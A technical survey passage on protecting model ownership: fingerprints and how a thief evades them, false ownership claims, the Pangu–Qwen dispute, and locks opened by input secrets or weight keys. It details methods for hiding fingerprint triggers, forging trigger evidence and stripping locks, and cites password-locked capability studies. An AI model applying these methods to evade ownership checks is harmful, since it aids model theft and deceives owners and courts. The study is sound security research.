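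A thief can also weaken some statistical marks. One scheme trains the model to favor certain pairs of tokens when it answers questions on a chosen subject, such as health, and the owner checks for the mark by counting how often those pairs occur. However, the bias spreads to other subjects. When Nasery and colleagues prompted such a model with only a common English word, about 35% of the resulting texts showed significant traces of the mark. A thief can compare the model's probabilities with those of an unrelated model that uses the same tokens, identify many of the favored pairs, and make them less likely.

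For eight of the ten schemes, the best attack hid every trigger. It hid 94% of triggers for EditMF, which plants invented facts about nonexistent novels, and 65% for the statistical mark. Nasery and colleagues measured usefulness by average accuracy on four benchmarks. Suppressing replies usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 to 10% relative to the same model without the attack, and refusing strange inputs barely lowered it.

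The perfect scores are best cases. When the owner accepts a match anywhere in the reply, the attacks hid about 95% of the triggers for Chain&Hash and 90% for FPEdit, another scheme with preset replies. These percentages are also per trigger, and an owner may need only a few matches to identify a model. Chain&Hash had 128 triggers in this test, so hiding 95% of them still leaves about six matches. If an innocent model had a one-in-1,000 chance of producing each preset word, the probability of six or more matches would be about 5 in a billion. The statistical mark also still showed in about 35 of 100 queries, at a level that an innocent model should reach in about one of 100. An owner with enough triggers could still identify some of these copies, as long as the service kept answering her queries.

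The study does not consider an owner who obtains the weights. She could run the model on her own computer without the service's filter, and the triggers that the service was hiding would work again. This would have been possible with miqu, whose files anyone could download. Nasery and colleagues also tested only ordinary chat models, without tools or long reasoning, and did not attack fingerprints that require white-box access.

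### How newer schemes respond

Xiong and colleagues designed iSeal for a thief who controls everything between the owner's query and the reply:

1. A registration authority draws a secret key of 32 hexadecimal digits and uses it to set up an encoder, a small fixed network that turns a sentence into a meaningless string.
2. The owner fine-tunes her model to turn such strings back into the original sentences.
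3. To test a suspect, a judge picks a sentence from a set that the authority holds, encodes it and sends the string to the suspect's API.
4. The judge calls the suspect a copy if the reply is similar enough to the sentence. An exact match is unnecessary.

The model's replies also carry redundancy from a Reed-Solomon code, the kind of error correction that allows a scratched CD to play. If the code expands a message from $n$ symbols to $N$, the judge can recover the message after as many as

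$$\left\lfloor \frac{N-n}{2} \right\rfloor$$

symbols have changed. With 40 symbols expanded to 60, that is 10. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because deleting one symbol shifts all those after it and can count as many changes. In practice, the test still worked when Xiong and colleagues deleted words, swapped in synonyms or paraphrased the replies.

The scheme has a reported success rate of 100% on 12 models against more than 10 attacks. In one attack, a thief learns a string and its paired sentence, perhaps from an earlier lawsuit, and trains the model to forget the pair. The scheme's success rate after this attack was 99.8%, while the older trigger schemes failed within a few rounds of training.

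The queries in Xiong and colleagues' design are strings of hexadecimal digits, which a service could probably recognize and refuse without affecting many customers. They report no test of such a filter. The standard encoder is also linear, so someone who collected as many independent pairs as the encoder has dimensions could, in principle, solve for it with ordinary algebra. The design protects against a thief who has seen a few pairs, as they claim, but it may not protect against one who has seen thousands.

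In the multiple-choice test by Wu and colleagues, the prefix added to each question can also look unnatural. They therefore tried splitting the added text into four or eight pieces scattered through the question. This made the prompts more natural, and the test still worked well. The scattered version was also harder to erase. In one experiment, an attacker received half of the prompts and trained the model to answer them normally. Those prompts eventually stopped working altogether, but with eight pieces, at least 80% of the prompts the attacker had not seen still produced the preset letter.

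They also found that paraphrasing the prompts weakened the test, but merging the model with another did not. The merge was an easy case because the other model was the instruction-following version of the same base model. Wu and colleagues assume that the service answers the owner's prompts, and their main experiments do not include the kind of suppression that Nasery and colleagues used. Suppression would probably do more harm to the thief's service under this test. A service that avoids the model's favorite letter will also get ordinary multiple-choice questions wrong, and high confidence is a poor way to spot the owner's prompts because models are often confident of ordinary answers.

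The test by Sun and colleagues looks for patterns of meaning in a model's answers to everyday questions, so it avoids strange queries and fixed replies. A thief might still learn the patterns by comparing the model with others, as he can with a statistical mark.

### From a positive test to a claim of ownership

Suppose the test succeeds. To conclude that the suspect model is an unauthorized copy of her own, the claimant needs several premises:

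1. The suspect matches the claimant's secret closely enough to reach the threshold.
2. A model that someone developed independently would almost never do so.
3. The suspect therefore shares weights with the claimant's model.
4. The claimant's model came first, so the suspect derives from it and not the other way around.
5. The claimant made her model herself and did not take it from somebody else.
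6. The suspect's developer had no permission to use it.

The test itself establishes only the first premise. The sixth is a legal question, but a dispute can arise over any of the others.

A thief can fine-tune his own triggers into a stolen model and then claim it as his, which Guo and colleagues call an ambiguity attack. Both he and the owner can then pass a test on his copy. Both sets of triggers are good evidence that the copy shares weights with the model each of them presents, but they don't show who had the model first. Lee and colleagues argue that a second mark gains the thief little by itself, because the owner's mark is still there. Xiong and colleagues added five more marks to each of four models and could still detect the original one. The owner also has better evidence than the thief, because she can produce a version that carries only her mark, and he would have to remove her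 mark to do the same.

A claimant can also construct the secret after seeing the suspect model. With the scheme by Uchida and colleagues, this takes almost no effort for someone who has the weights. He chooses any 256 bits, such as an encoding of his name, and draws a random matrix $X$. About half the rows will give the wrong bit. He multiplies each of those rows by −1, which reverses the sign of its sum, so all 256 bits match. The chance of matching all 256 bits by accident is about one in $10^{77}$, but that figure applies only if $X$ was chosen independently of the model.

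A dishonest claimant can fake trigger evidence by sending odd images to the suspect model and recording its outputs as the "preset" ones. He can also adjust his own model to produce the same outputs. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, fine-tuned weak language models to pass black-box tests as stronger ones. Their concern was API providers who cheat their customers, but a claimant could use the same approach to make his own model resemble the one he wants to claim.

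A timestamp defeats ownership claims constructed after the accused model appears. The claimant publishes a commitment to the secret and to their model, with a date that a judge can verify, and the judge ignores any commitment dated too late. But Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that a dishonest accuser can still succeed with an honest timestamp by preparing a false claim before the accused model exists.

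Their accuser trains a classifier of his own on data similar to what the future victim will use. He then makes adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice that cause a classifier to give a wrong answer. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $y'$, he looks for the change $r$ that minimizes

$$L\big(F(x+r),\, y'\big) + \alpha \lVert r \rVert .$$

The first term is small when the accuser's classifier $F$ outputs $y'$, and the second keeps the change to the image small. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning they also fool other models trained for the same task. The accuser commits to these images as his triggers before he makes a claim.

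When a competitor later releases a model, the judge checks that the accuser's model gives the preset labels, that the suspect model gives them too, that the commitment is valid, and that it is older than any commitment from the suspect's developer. All four checks can succeed even if the developer copied nothing. The second check is not evidence of copying in this case, because the accuser picked triggers that independent models are likely to match. The calculation for 20 randomly labeled triggers does not protect the developer, because it assumes the accuser drew the labels at random.

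Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 ownership schemes and found that all fit this general procedure. They tested false claims against several well-known schemes and succeeded against every one, including in a test on the model behind Amazon's Rekognition image service. The scheme by Adi and colleagues is easy to abuse because the accuser can choose whichever wrong labels the altered images produce. A scheme that requires one particular wrong label is harder to abuse because images altered to produce a specific label transfer less well to other models.

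These experiments used image models, but language models may have the same problem. A dishonest accuser could continue Wu and colleagues' prefix search past the point where they stop it, until the prefixes also influence unrelated models.

### What timestamps, registration and judges repair

The remedies apply to different premises, so an owner may need more than one of them.

| Measure | What it repairs | What it leaves open |
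|---|---|---|
| Timestamped commitment to the secret and the model | Secrets fitted to a finished model, and marks that a thief adds after the owner's commitment | Triggers designed in advance to fool independent models |
| Registration of the model with an authority | Doubt about which model the claimant had, and when | A thief who registers before the owner does |
| Key or signature bound to the owner's identity | Somebody else presenting the owner's secret as his own | Whether the owner's model came first |
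| Triggers chosen by the judge | Triggers that the claimant fitted to the suspect or designed to fool many models | A thief who trained a real second mark into his copy |

*A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2020) explains that a watermark with no link to its owner can still help the owner recognize a stolen model, but is of little use for claiming copyright before a third party. The owner can create this link by putting a digital signature into the watermark or the triggers. The link becomes important once a trial has made the triggers public, because anyone can then repeat the test and claim the result as their own.

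A scheme can also limit the claimant's freedom by deriving the preset replies from the triggers with a cryptographic hash, a function whose output nobody can predict without computing it. If each reply depended only on its own trigger, a forger facing a classifier with 10 classes could try about 200 images and keep the 20 that happened to match. Chaining the triggers together prevents this, because changing one changes all the replies. The judge must still require a large share of the replies to match. If 10 matches out of 20 are enough, about one random set in 139,000 passes, and a computer can try that many quickly. Requiring all 20 raises the number of attempts needed to about $10^{20}$.

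In iSeal, the authority supplies the key and the sentences, and the judge decides which sentence to use, so a claimant cannot submit adversarial examples as triggers. However, everyone has to trust the authority, and the owner must take part before the leak. When the claimant chooses the triggers, the judge could try them on several models known to be independent. If those models also give the preset answers, the triggers prove nothing. Liu and colleagues' procedure does not include this check. Their judge uses his own triggers to set one threshold in advance for all claims.

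### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen

Registration and timestamps don't help when the evidence is an intrinsic fingerprint measured after both models are public. In July 2025, Yoon, Chun and colleagues claimed in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had derived its language model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B instead of training it from scratch. They used the method that LeaFBench calls PDF, which compares the spread of the attention weights in each layer. The two models' curves across layers had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in perfect proportion. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture of experts, a model with many parallel subnetworks that uses only a few of them for each token. Yoon and colleagues suggested that Huawei had used upcycling, in which a developer copies parts of an ordinary model to create the experts and then continues training.

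Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which had developed Pangu, denied this. It said that it had not built the model by further training another company's model, that the architecture contained important innovations, and that the team had followed the licenses for the open-source code it used. A reply on the analysis's GitHub page also criticized the method, saying that the same calculation gave correlations above 0.8 for other pairs of models that nobody had accused of copying.

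That is a serious objection to the second premise. Suppose that the curves of most language models follow a common trend from the first layer to the last, and that this trend accounts for a share $s$ of the variation in each curve. If the rest of the variation is unrelated, the expected correlation between two independent models is $s$. With $s = 0.85$, unrelated models would typically score about 0.85, and 0.927 would look much less remarkable. Interpreting the score therefore requires knowing how often independent models of similar design exceed it.

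PDF was the most accurate test in LeaFBench, which gives the accusers some support. But Pangu Pro MoE has about 72 billion weights, far more than any model in that benchmark, and a different architecture, so the same threshold may not apply. The correlation is a good reason to investigate, but it does not establish copying on its own.

Even proof of shared weights would leave part of the dispute open. A correlation is the same in both directions, so the claim that Pangu came from Qwen depends on the dates, and Qwen 2.5 had come out months earlier. Alibaba had also published the 14-billion-weight version under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets others modify it and build on it. Using the model would therefore have been allowed in itself, and the complaint would be that Huawei had concealed where Pangu came from. Dated checkpoints from the beginning of Pangu's training would be much stronger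 evidence than the correlation. The earliest ones should resemble Qwen most closely if Pangu was upcycled from it, but no more than unrelated models do if Pangu started from random weights.

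## Locks opened by a secret in the input

An owner can train a model to work well only on inputs that carry a secret. The owner can then release all the weights, and the model will still be useless to most people who copy it. The secret may be a way of scrambling an image, a visual style, or a phrase at the start of a question. Let $f$ be the model and $t_k(x)$ be the input $x$ with the secret $k$ added. Then $f(t_k(x))$ should be correct about as often as an ordinary model's answer, while $f(x)$ and $f(t_{k'}(x))$, where $k'$ is a wrong secret, should usually be wrong.

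The secret changes only the input, unlike a key that the user applies to the weights. The model gives good answers with the secret and fails without it, which is the reverse of how a watermark's trigger works.

AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection*, call the two requirements usability and unusability. Their unusability requirement is stricter than the definition above because the model must also perform badly after a thief retrains it with a made-up key.

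### Scrambled images

Their lock for image classifiers works as follows:

1. The owner cuts every training image into square blocks, for example of 4 by 4 pixels. With three color values per pixel, a block holds 48 numbers.
2. She rearranges the 48 numbers in an order that the key determines, using the same order in every block.
3. She puts the blocks back in place and trains the network on the scrambled images.
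4. An authorized user scrambles each new image in the same way before giving it to the model.

The network can still learn because a given edge or texture always turns into the same scrambled pattern. In a variant, the key selects about half the positions in a block and inverts their values, as in a photographic negative.

The same two researchers tested both versions at several block sizes in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (MaungMaung and Kiya, 2021). The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing scores 10% and an unprotected network scored 95.5%. The wrong-key column is an average over 1,000 random keys.

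| Scrambling | Block size | Right key | Wrong key | Plain images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging | 2 × 2 | 94.8% | 36.4% | 31.4% |
| Rearranging | 4 × 4 | 92.6% | 20.2% | 27.8% |
| Rearranging | 16 × 16 | 77.2% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Inverting | 4 × 4 | 93.4% | 12.7% | 12.2% |
| Inverting | 16 × 16 | 92.7% | 88.3% | 89.0% |

Rearranging larger blocks makes the lock stronger but lowers accuracy for authorized users, because it destroys more of the image. The lock in the last row gives little protection. It has $2^{768}$ possible keys, but nearly all of them work, so the number of keys is a poor measure of security. Inverting with 4 by 4 blocks did best on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Accuracy was 72.6% with the right key and below 1% without it, compared with 73.7% for an unprotected network.

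A thief can also search for the key by starting with a random one and swapping two entries at a time, keeping each swap that improves accuracy on some labeled images. Trying every pair takes only 1,128 swaps for a key with 48 positions. This search raised accuracy to just 25.7% against the 4 by 4 rearranging lock and 37.4% against the inverting lock, but it reached 81.0% against a third version, which encrypts the values at secret positions. MaungMaung and Kiya explain that the encrypted values carry almost no information, so the network learns to rely on the others, and a roughly correct key is enough.

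### An image edit as the key

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ModelLock*, use an image editor that follows written instructions. The owner chooses an instruction, such as "with oil pastel", and has the editor apply it to 95% of her training images, which keep their correct labels. She leaves the other 5% unedited and labels them all as an additional, meaningless class. Then she fine-tunes an existing image model on the mixture. If $G$ is the editor, the edited image is a blend,

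$$x' = (1-\gamma)\,x + \gamma\, G(x, \text{instruction}),$$

in which $\gamma$ sets how strongly the edit shows. Authorized users edit their own images in the same way before the model sees them.

Across four networks and five image collections, the oil-pastel lock averaged 92.4% accuracy with the key and 3.0% without it, compared with 93.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, the locked models scored almost zero on unedited images, far worse than guessing, because they put those images in the meaningless class. This doesn't show that they can't recognize the images. A thief could delete that class and take the model's next choice, but how often that choice would be right is an open question.

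Wrong instructions worked surprisingly well. On cat and dog photographs, where one of the locked models scored 92.1% with the key, random instructions averaged 62.8%. That average fell to 6.5% when the owner had also customized the editor with a small set of extra weights unknown to the thief. In another test, the thief had ten edited images and asked GPT-4V, a model that can describe pictures, to guess the instruction. Its five guesses against the customized editor averaged 37.2%, but the best reached 78.8%, and a thief with some labeled images could test the guesses to find the best one.

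### Wake words for language models

*Identity Lock* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. The owner puts a phrase such as "Hey! SylphicMind!" in front of 90% of her training questions and keeps their correct answers. She leaves the phrase off the remaining 10% and replaces their answers with "Sorry, I don't know." After fine-tuning on this mixture, the model answers questions that begin with the phrase and refuses the rest.

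One Llama model with 8 billion weights answered 68.5% of a large set of exam questions correctly when the input contained the secret phrase, compared with 69.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Without the phrase, it "passed" 0.7% of them. Su and colleagues define a pass as a correct answer, but they report a 100% pass rate for ordinary models whose accuracy is far lower, so they apparently counted every reply that was not a refusal. The lock's effect on accuracy varied between models. A Mistral model's accuracy on one English subset fell from 50.7% to 36.3% even with the phrase, while GPT-4o mini's rose from 70% to 77%. GPT-4o mini also answered 19% of medical questions without the phrase.

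An invented wake word was safer than an ordinary one. When the wake word was "Vivid", the synonyms "Bright", "Lively" and "Vibrant" also opened the lock, with about 60% accuracy, and the unrelated word "Spark" opened it for a third of the questions. When the wake word was "SylphicMind", "Echo" and "Spark" never opened the lock. Two of three near-synonyms gave 0.2% accuracy, but the third, "EtherealMind", gave 60.6%.

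Su and colleagues argue that random guessing would be easy to detect because it would trigger so many refusals. That holds for a model on the owner's server. A thief with the weights can guess on his own computer, where nobody is monitoring the refusals, and use each one to rule out a word.

### Why a thief may not need the secret

The main objection to these locks is that a thief who has all the weights can change the model instead of finding the secret. The weights still contain the ability, since they produce good answers whenever the secret is present. Further training can make the model answer ordinary inputs well too, and this should take much less data than teaching the ability from scratch. If all these claims are true, the thief's model ends up well above the retraining baseline, and the lock only delays him.

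A thief with a leaked model has its weights by definition. Su and colleagues avoid the objection by assuming a thief who has instead stolen a password for the owner's API and can only send requests, so their tests give little evidence about leaked weights.

*Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of a lock that leaves the model's ability in place. The method directly edits a few weights of a finished model. One artificial neuron detects a small patch that authorized users paste into a corner of the image. Unless that neuron fires, random numbers replace the last layer's biases, the constants added to the class scores. This simplest version leaves almost all of the network unchanged, so a thief who understood the design would have to repair ten numbers in a ten-class classifier. Sutton and colleagues recommend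 combining several detectors and disruptors to make the lock harder to remove.

With scrambled images the claim needs more care, because the network has learned to recognize scrambled pictures and has never seen plain ones. But the difference between the two is simple arithmetic. If $b$ is the list of 48 numbers in a block, rearranging and inverting turn it into

$$b' = Pb + c,$$

where $P$ is a 48 by 48 matrix and $c$ a list of 48 constants. A thief can put a new layer of this form in front of the stolen network and train only that layer. It has $48 \times 48 + 48 = 2{,}352$ adjustable numbers, and one setting of them reproduces the secret exactly. Training might not find that setting, but the task is far smaller than training a network with millions of weights. The attacks that AprilPyone and Kiya tried do not include this one.

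*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) found that further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to unlock language models that normally required a password in the prompt. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) treats this as a basic weakness of keys made of ordinary text and proposes a key that rearranges the weights instead.

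### Fine-tuning with 100, 500 and 1,000 images

AprilPyone and Kiya ran the experiment on their own image locks, first in 2020 and again in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2021). Both times the thief had 100, 500 or 1,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images and made 30 training passes over them. In 2020 he scrambled the images with a made-up key and trained the model to accept it, while in the later test he fine-tuned the model to work without a key. The table compares the results for the rearranging lock with 2 by 2 blocks. With the right key, the model scored about 95% under this lock.

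| Thief's images | Training with a made-up key | Training to remove the key |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.6% | 33.9% |
| 500 | 34.4% | 70.7% |
| 1,000 | 46.5% | 78.0% |

The lock looks strong in the middle column but weak in the right one, which is the fairer test because a thief would rather have a model that works on plain images than one that needs his own key. The inverting lock did little better, with the attack reaching 75.0% after 1,000 images. The later paper also reports locks that scramble the numbers inside the network instead of the image. The attack reached between 69.4% and 94.6% against those locks after 1,000 images, depending on the layer.

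In both papers, AprilPyone and Kiya compare these results with the accuracy that the right key gives, and they count the shortfall as evidence of robustness. A comparison with a new network trained on the same 100, 500 or 1,000 images would be more useful, but neither paper reports one, although they write that an attack is practical only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model.

The results are hard to interpret without that baseline. Suppose a new network would reach 50% with 1,000 images. The thief would then do worse with the made-up key than if he had ignored the stolen weights, so the lock would have worked perfectly against that attack. Removing the key would put him 28 points ahead of the new network, compared with about 45 points if the model had no lock, so the lock would have taken away a bit more than a third of his gain from the theft.

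A different experiment by MaungMaung and Kiya comes closest to providing a real baseline. They briefly retrained CIFAR-100 networks for CIFAR-10. An unprotected network reached 90.6% accuracy, one with the rearranging lock 83.5%, and one that combined all three kinds of scrambling 71.1%. So a lock makes the weights a poorer starting point for a new task. But a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 reached 95.5%, so a thief with all those images and enough computing power would have no reason to start from any of the three.

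*IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists resistance to fine-tuning among the usual measures of a model lock's robustness, but neither *ModelLock* nor *Identity Lock* reports testing it. Gao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning will not easily restore their models without the private training data, because the models learned from completely different images. This seems to conflict with their remark that some of the edits are almost imperceptible. If edited and unedited images look nearly the same, retraining the model to treat them the same way should be fairly easy.

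### A thief without suitable data

These locks may still stop thieves who have no data for fine-tuning, and the experiments give this some support. Fine-tuning on 100 images to remove the key from the rearranging lock raised accuracy on plain images only from 31.4% to 33.9%. Greenblatt and colleagues likewise warn that unlocking may be unreliable without good demonstrations. A thief without data could also train only a very poor model from scratch, and so would gain the most from an unlocked copy.

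The reply holds only if examples of the task are scarce and the thief has no other model that can produce them. Scarcity is plausible for a rare disease or a company's private records, but not for everyday photographs. A thief who steals a language model can usually get examples by asking an open model to write good answers. A lock on a language model is therefore most likely to hold when no person or model available to the thief can demonstrate the locked ability.

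The lock must also make the model perform badly without the key. ModelLock was weakest on chest X-rays, a kind of data that few people have. On a standard collection with 14 diagnoses, one model had an AUC of 0.827 with the key and still 0.702 without it, where 0.5 is random guessing. A thief with no images at all would have had a mediocre but working model.

Finally, a lock no longer deters anyone once one person with suitable data removes it and shares the repaired weights, as hobbyists shared their reworked versions of miqu. If a model spreads publicly, its lock has to withstand the most capable person who tries to remove it.

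### Shared secrets and hosted services

A lock of this kind opens for anyone who supplies the secret, including people who got it from an authorized user. The owner cannot change the secret in a file that has already leaked, so anyone who learns it can use that copy. *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) makes this criticism of password locks in general, including Identity Lock, and adds that a thief may be able to guess the password or extract it from the model. Wake words are short enough to send in a text message. ModelLock's secret is bulkier, since a user needs the instruction, the customized editor and its settings, but an employee who can copy a model can copy those as well.

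Sutton and colleagues' method lets the owner lock each customer's copy differently without retraining, so one customer's patch should not open another's model. This would not have helped in a case like miqu, where the employee could have posted the patch along with his company's copy.

Su and colleagues suggest that wake words offer some protection even after they leak, because a thief who sets up his own service would have to keep using the owner's name. But his service can add "Hey! SylphicMind!" to every question before passing it to the model, without his customers knowing.

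The owner's service can also add the secret to legitimate users' inputs, so that they get full performance without knowing it. The model still counts as locked, because the definition concerns the weights on their own. Someone who copies the weight file but not the program that adds the secret has a model that works badly. This protection depends on keeping the two apart. AprilPyone and Kiya note that the key has to be stored wherever the model is deployed, and an intruder who copies everything on that server gets both. Adding the secret on a separate machine would guard against this, but not against the thief that Su and colleagues have in mind, who has a stolen API password. The service would add the wake words to that thief's inputs too.

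He and colleagues replace the secret with a check of the customer's identity, so there is no password to pass on. The service then attaches small sets of extra weights that make the model refuse any feature the customer has not paid for, such as solving math problems. But the underlying model is complete and unlocked, so a thief who obtained the weights could run it without the extra ones. He and colleagues assume that attackers have only black-box access to the service, so their method controls access to a hosted model and does not lock a leaked one.

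## Locks opened by a key to the weights or by the hardware

A thief who copies a model locked with a wake word has everything it needs to give good answers except the phrase. An owner can instead put the secret into the weights, so that the stored file is not yet a good model. If $\theta$ stands for the good weights and $\theta'$ for the stored ones, an authorized user needs a key $k$ to restore

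$$\theta = U_k(\theta') .$$

A leak of the file then exposes only $\theta'$. The lock can still fail if $\theta'$ is so close to $\theta$ that a little training repairs it, or if the thief copies $\theta$ itself from a machine running the model.

### Encrypting every weight

Alam, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, encrypt all the weights of a finished model. A master key generates a separate key $k_i$ for each weight $w_i$, and the file stores

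$$w_i' = S[\,w_i \oplus k_i\,] .$$

Here $\oplus$ flips the bits of $w_i$ wherever $k_i$ has a 1, and $S$ is a public table from the AES encryption standard that replaces each byte with another. The user supplies the master key with every query, and the software reverses both steps before computing an answer.

They tested this encryption on three small image classifiers with between 86,000 and 1.25 million weights. The models kept their accuracy with the right key and did no better than guessing when tried with 100 random wrong keys. Fine-tuning the encrypted weights on 10% of the training data also never raised accuracy above guessing, probably because scrambling the bits of a number like 0.02 can turn it into something like $10^{30}$, which is a very poor starting point for training.

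A sensible thief would discard the locked weights and train a new network on the same data, which should do much better than guessing. No lock can push the thief's accuracy below this retraining baseline, but ordinary encryption of the whole file protects the model equally well.

Deep-Lock may be weaker than ordinary encryption. Anyone who knows both the original and the locked value of a weight can calculate its key, because $k_i = S^{-1}[w_i'] \oplus w_i$. In the standard AES procedure for generating keys, a run of derived keys as long as the master key determines all the others. With a 128-bit master key and 32-bit weights, four neighboring weights could be enough to recover every key. A thief might know their original values if the owner started from a public model and left some layers unchanged.

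Alam and colleagues argue that Deep-Lock improves on ordinary license checks, which leave an unlocked model in memory once the user has passed, because it decrypts the weights anew for each query. But the decrypted weights still have to exist while the computer is using them, and a thief who controls the computer could copy them then. On a device, Alam and colleagues propose keeping the master key in a security chip and assume that nobody can extract it.

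### A key inside the processor

HPNN, a 2020 design by Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, makes the processor itself part of the lock. The chip stores a key and uses it to alter the outputs of neurons. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple function $f$. Suppose that each key bit $k_j$ determines whether the chip reverses the sign of one neuron's sum:

$$y_j = f\big((-1)^{k_j}\,(w_j \cdot x + b_j)\big) .$$

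The owner trains the network with these sign reversals in place, so the weights are fitted to the key. An ordinary chip does not reverse any signs, so about half the neurons receive a sum with the wrong sign.

This kind of lock hides much less than encryption does. Flipping the sign of a neuron's sum has the same effect as flipping the signs of its weights $w_j$ and its constant $b_j$. The leaked file therefore contains every number at its correct magnitude, and the thief lacks only one bit per neuron, namely whether its signs are flipped. Fine-tuning should start from a much better point than it would with Deep-Lock's scrambled numbers.

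Alam and colleagues cite the HPNN paper's own test of fine-tuning with 10% of the training data. Fine-tuning brought locked models to 82.43% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in 10 classes, and to 78.53% on CIFAR-10. They treat these figures as a weakness that Deep-Lock avoids. However, 10% of the data is 6,000 images for Fashion-MNIST and 5,000 for CIFAR-10, and they do not report how accurate a new network would be if trained on the same images. If a new network reached 70% on CIFAR-10, the leaked weights would give the thief about 8.5 extra points of accuracy, but if it reached 78%, HPNN would have worked because the weights would give almost no advantage.

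Unlike a password, a key in the chip lets the customer's employees use the model without seeing the key, so none of them can post it along with the weights. But if many chips share a key, someone who extracts it from one of them unlocks the model for everybody. Xue and colleagues list a design by Pan and others that derives the key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips, so each device has its own key. The owner then has to prepare a separate copy of the weights for every device.

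### Changing a few sensitive weights

Some weights matter far more than others, so an owner can ruin a model by changing only a few. In a lock that Xue and colleagues designed, AdvParams, she uses gradients to find them. A gradient measures how strongly the model's error responds to a small change in each weight. She slightly alters the weights with the greatest effect and keeps a record of the originals. The key is a list of positions and values,

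$$\kappa = \{(i, v_i) : i \in \mathcal{S}\},$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of altered weights. An authorized user writes each value $v_i$ back into position $i$.

The weakness is that further training may repair the damage, because nearly all the other weights are still good. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens. They locked a large image classifier for handwritten digits, then trained it for other tasks, as an owner might when updating her product. The table gives its accuracy without the key after this training. NNSplitter moves a small secret part of the weights out of the model, CoreLocker disables influential channels, and AdaLoc is their own method.

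| Lock | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 87.2% | 91.8% | 87.0% |
| NNSplitter | 90.3% | 93.4% | 86.2% |
| CoreLocker | 81.7% | 80.1% | 76.3% |
| AdaLoc | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% |

With the key, all four scored between 87% and 94%. An ordinary update therefore removed most or all of the protection provided by the three older locks, even though no one had attacked the model.

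AdaLoc ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their weights, takes the weights of the top 5% as the key, and replaces them with zeros in the public file. When the owner updates the model, she trains only the key weights. The update therefore changes only the key, and she doesn't have to lock the model again or send out a new copy. Without the key, the accuracy of a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 fell from 81.4% to 1.2%, and the accuracy of a text classifier with four classes fell from 87.2% to 25.3%, which is about chance.

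Wang and colleagues also prove that removing the largest weights, a fraction $\alpha$ of each layer, multiplies an upper bound on the variance of the network's output by about $(1-\alpha)^L$ over $L$ layers. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 50 layers, that is about 0.08. But the proof treats the weights as independent random numbers. Also, a classifier chooses the class with the highest score, so shrinking all the scores equally would not change its choice. The evidence that the lock works therefore comes from the experiments, not the proof.

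The AdaLoc row in the table does not describe an attack either, since a thief has no reason to leave 95% of the weights frozen. When Wang and colleagues let a thief fine-tune the locked model on up to 20% of the training data, the best accuracy was 6.1% on CIFAR-100, 26.6% on CIFAR-10 and 28.3% on Fashion-MNIST. These numbers are suspiciously low. Twenty percent of CIFAR-10 is 10,000 images, and a new network trained on that many would almost certainly beat 26.6%. So either the locked weights are a worse starting point than random ones, in which case the thief gains nothing from them, or the attack was weak. Comparing the attack with the retraining baseline would have settled this.

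AdaLoc has an advantage against any attack if the owner starts from a public model and trains only the key weights, because the key then contains everything the model learned from her private data. A thief could fill the zeros with values from the public model, but he would only get back that public model. This does not hold if she also trained the other weights privately. Wang and colleagues did not test models that generate text, and they leave for later work attackers who exploit the rule for choosing the key.

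### A secret rearrangement of the weights

The tiered language models in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (June 2026) use a key that moves weights around without changing their values. The lock also protects less. Everyone can use the public version as an ordinary language model, and the key adds abilities or knowledge that the public version lacks. The owner builds such a model as follows:

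1. She selects about 5% of the weights, in units such as a single neuron or an attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention layer). A random key pairs each unit with one in another layer, and applying the key swaps them.
2. She trains the model from scratch on public text in both arrangements. The swappable weights learn only from the keyed arrangement, so the public arrangement learns to rely on the other 95%.
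3. She freezes the other 95% and trains the swappable weights on private data in the keyed arrangement.

The last step could also change the public model, because both versions share the same numbers. The training therefore minimizes

$$L_{\text{private}} + \beta\, \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{before}} \,\|\, p_{\text{after}}\big),$$

where the second term measures how far the public model's predictions have moved from what they were before this step.

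The joint training is necessary because the swaps damage an ordinary model. When the researchers swapped 5% of the weights in a finished Qwen model with 8 billion weights, its score on a broad exam fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. An owner could not use these swaps to lock the whole model, since a thief would still have a model that answered about half the questions correctly.

The researchers built models with 180 million and 650 million weights. The keyed version of the larger one learned Spanish, while the public version showed no improvement. After training to follow instructions, the keyed version won more than 85% of its comparisons on a standard test, against about 15% for the public version. The keyed version of the smaller model also memorized short biographies of 400 invented people, each with an age, profession, hobby and salary, and recalled them all perfectly, while the public version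 recalled none.

They then tried three attacks, all on the smaller model and its biographies. In the most important one, a thief without the key fine-tuned the whole public model on half the biographies. The model soon recalled that half perfectly, but after 100 passes over the data it still recalled none of the other half. Two models that had never seen the biographies gave the same result, so the hidden copies had not helped the thief. Password locks are much weaker against this attack, because training on some of the locked material tends to unlock the rest.

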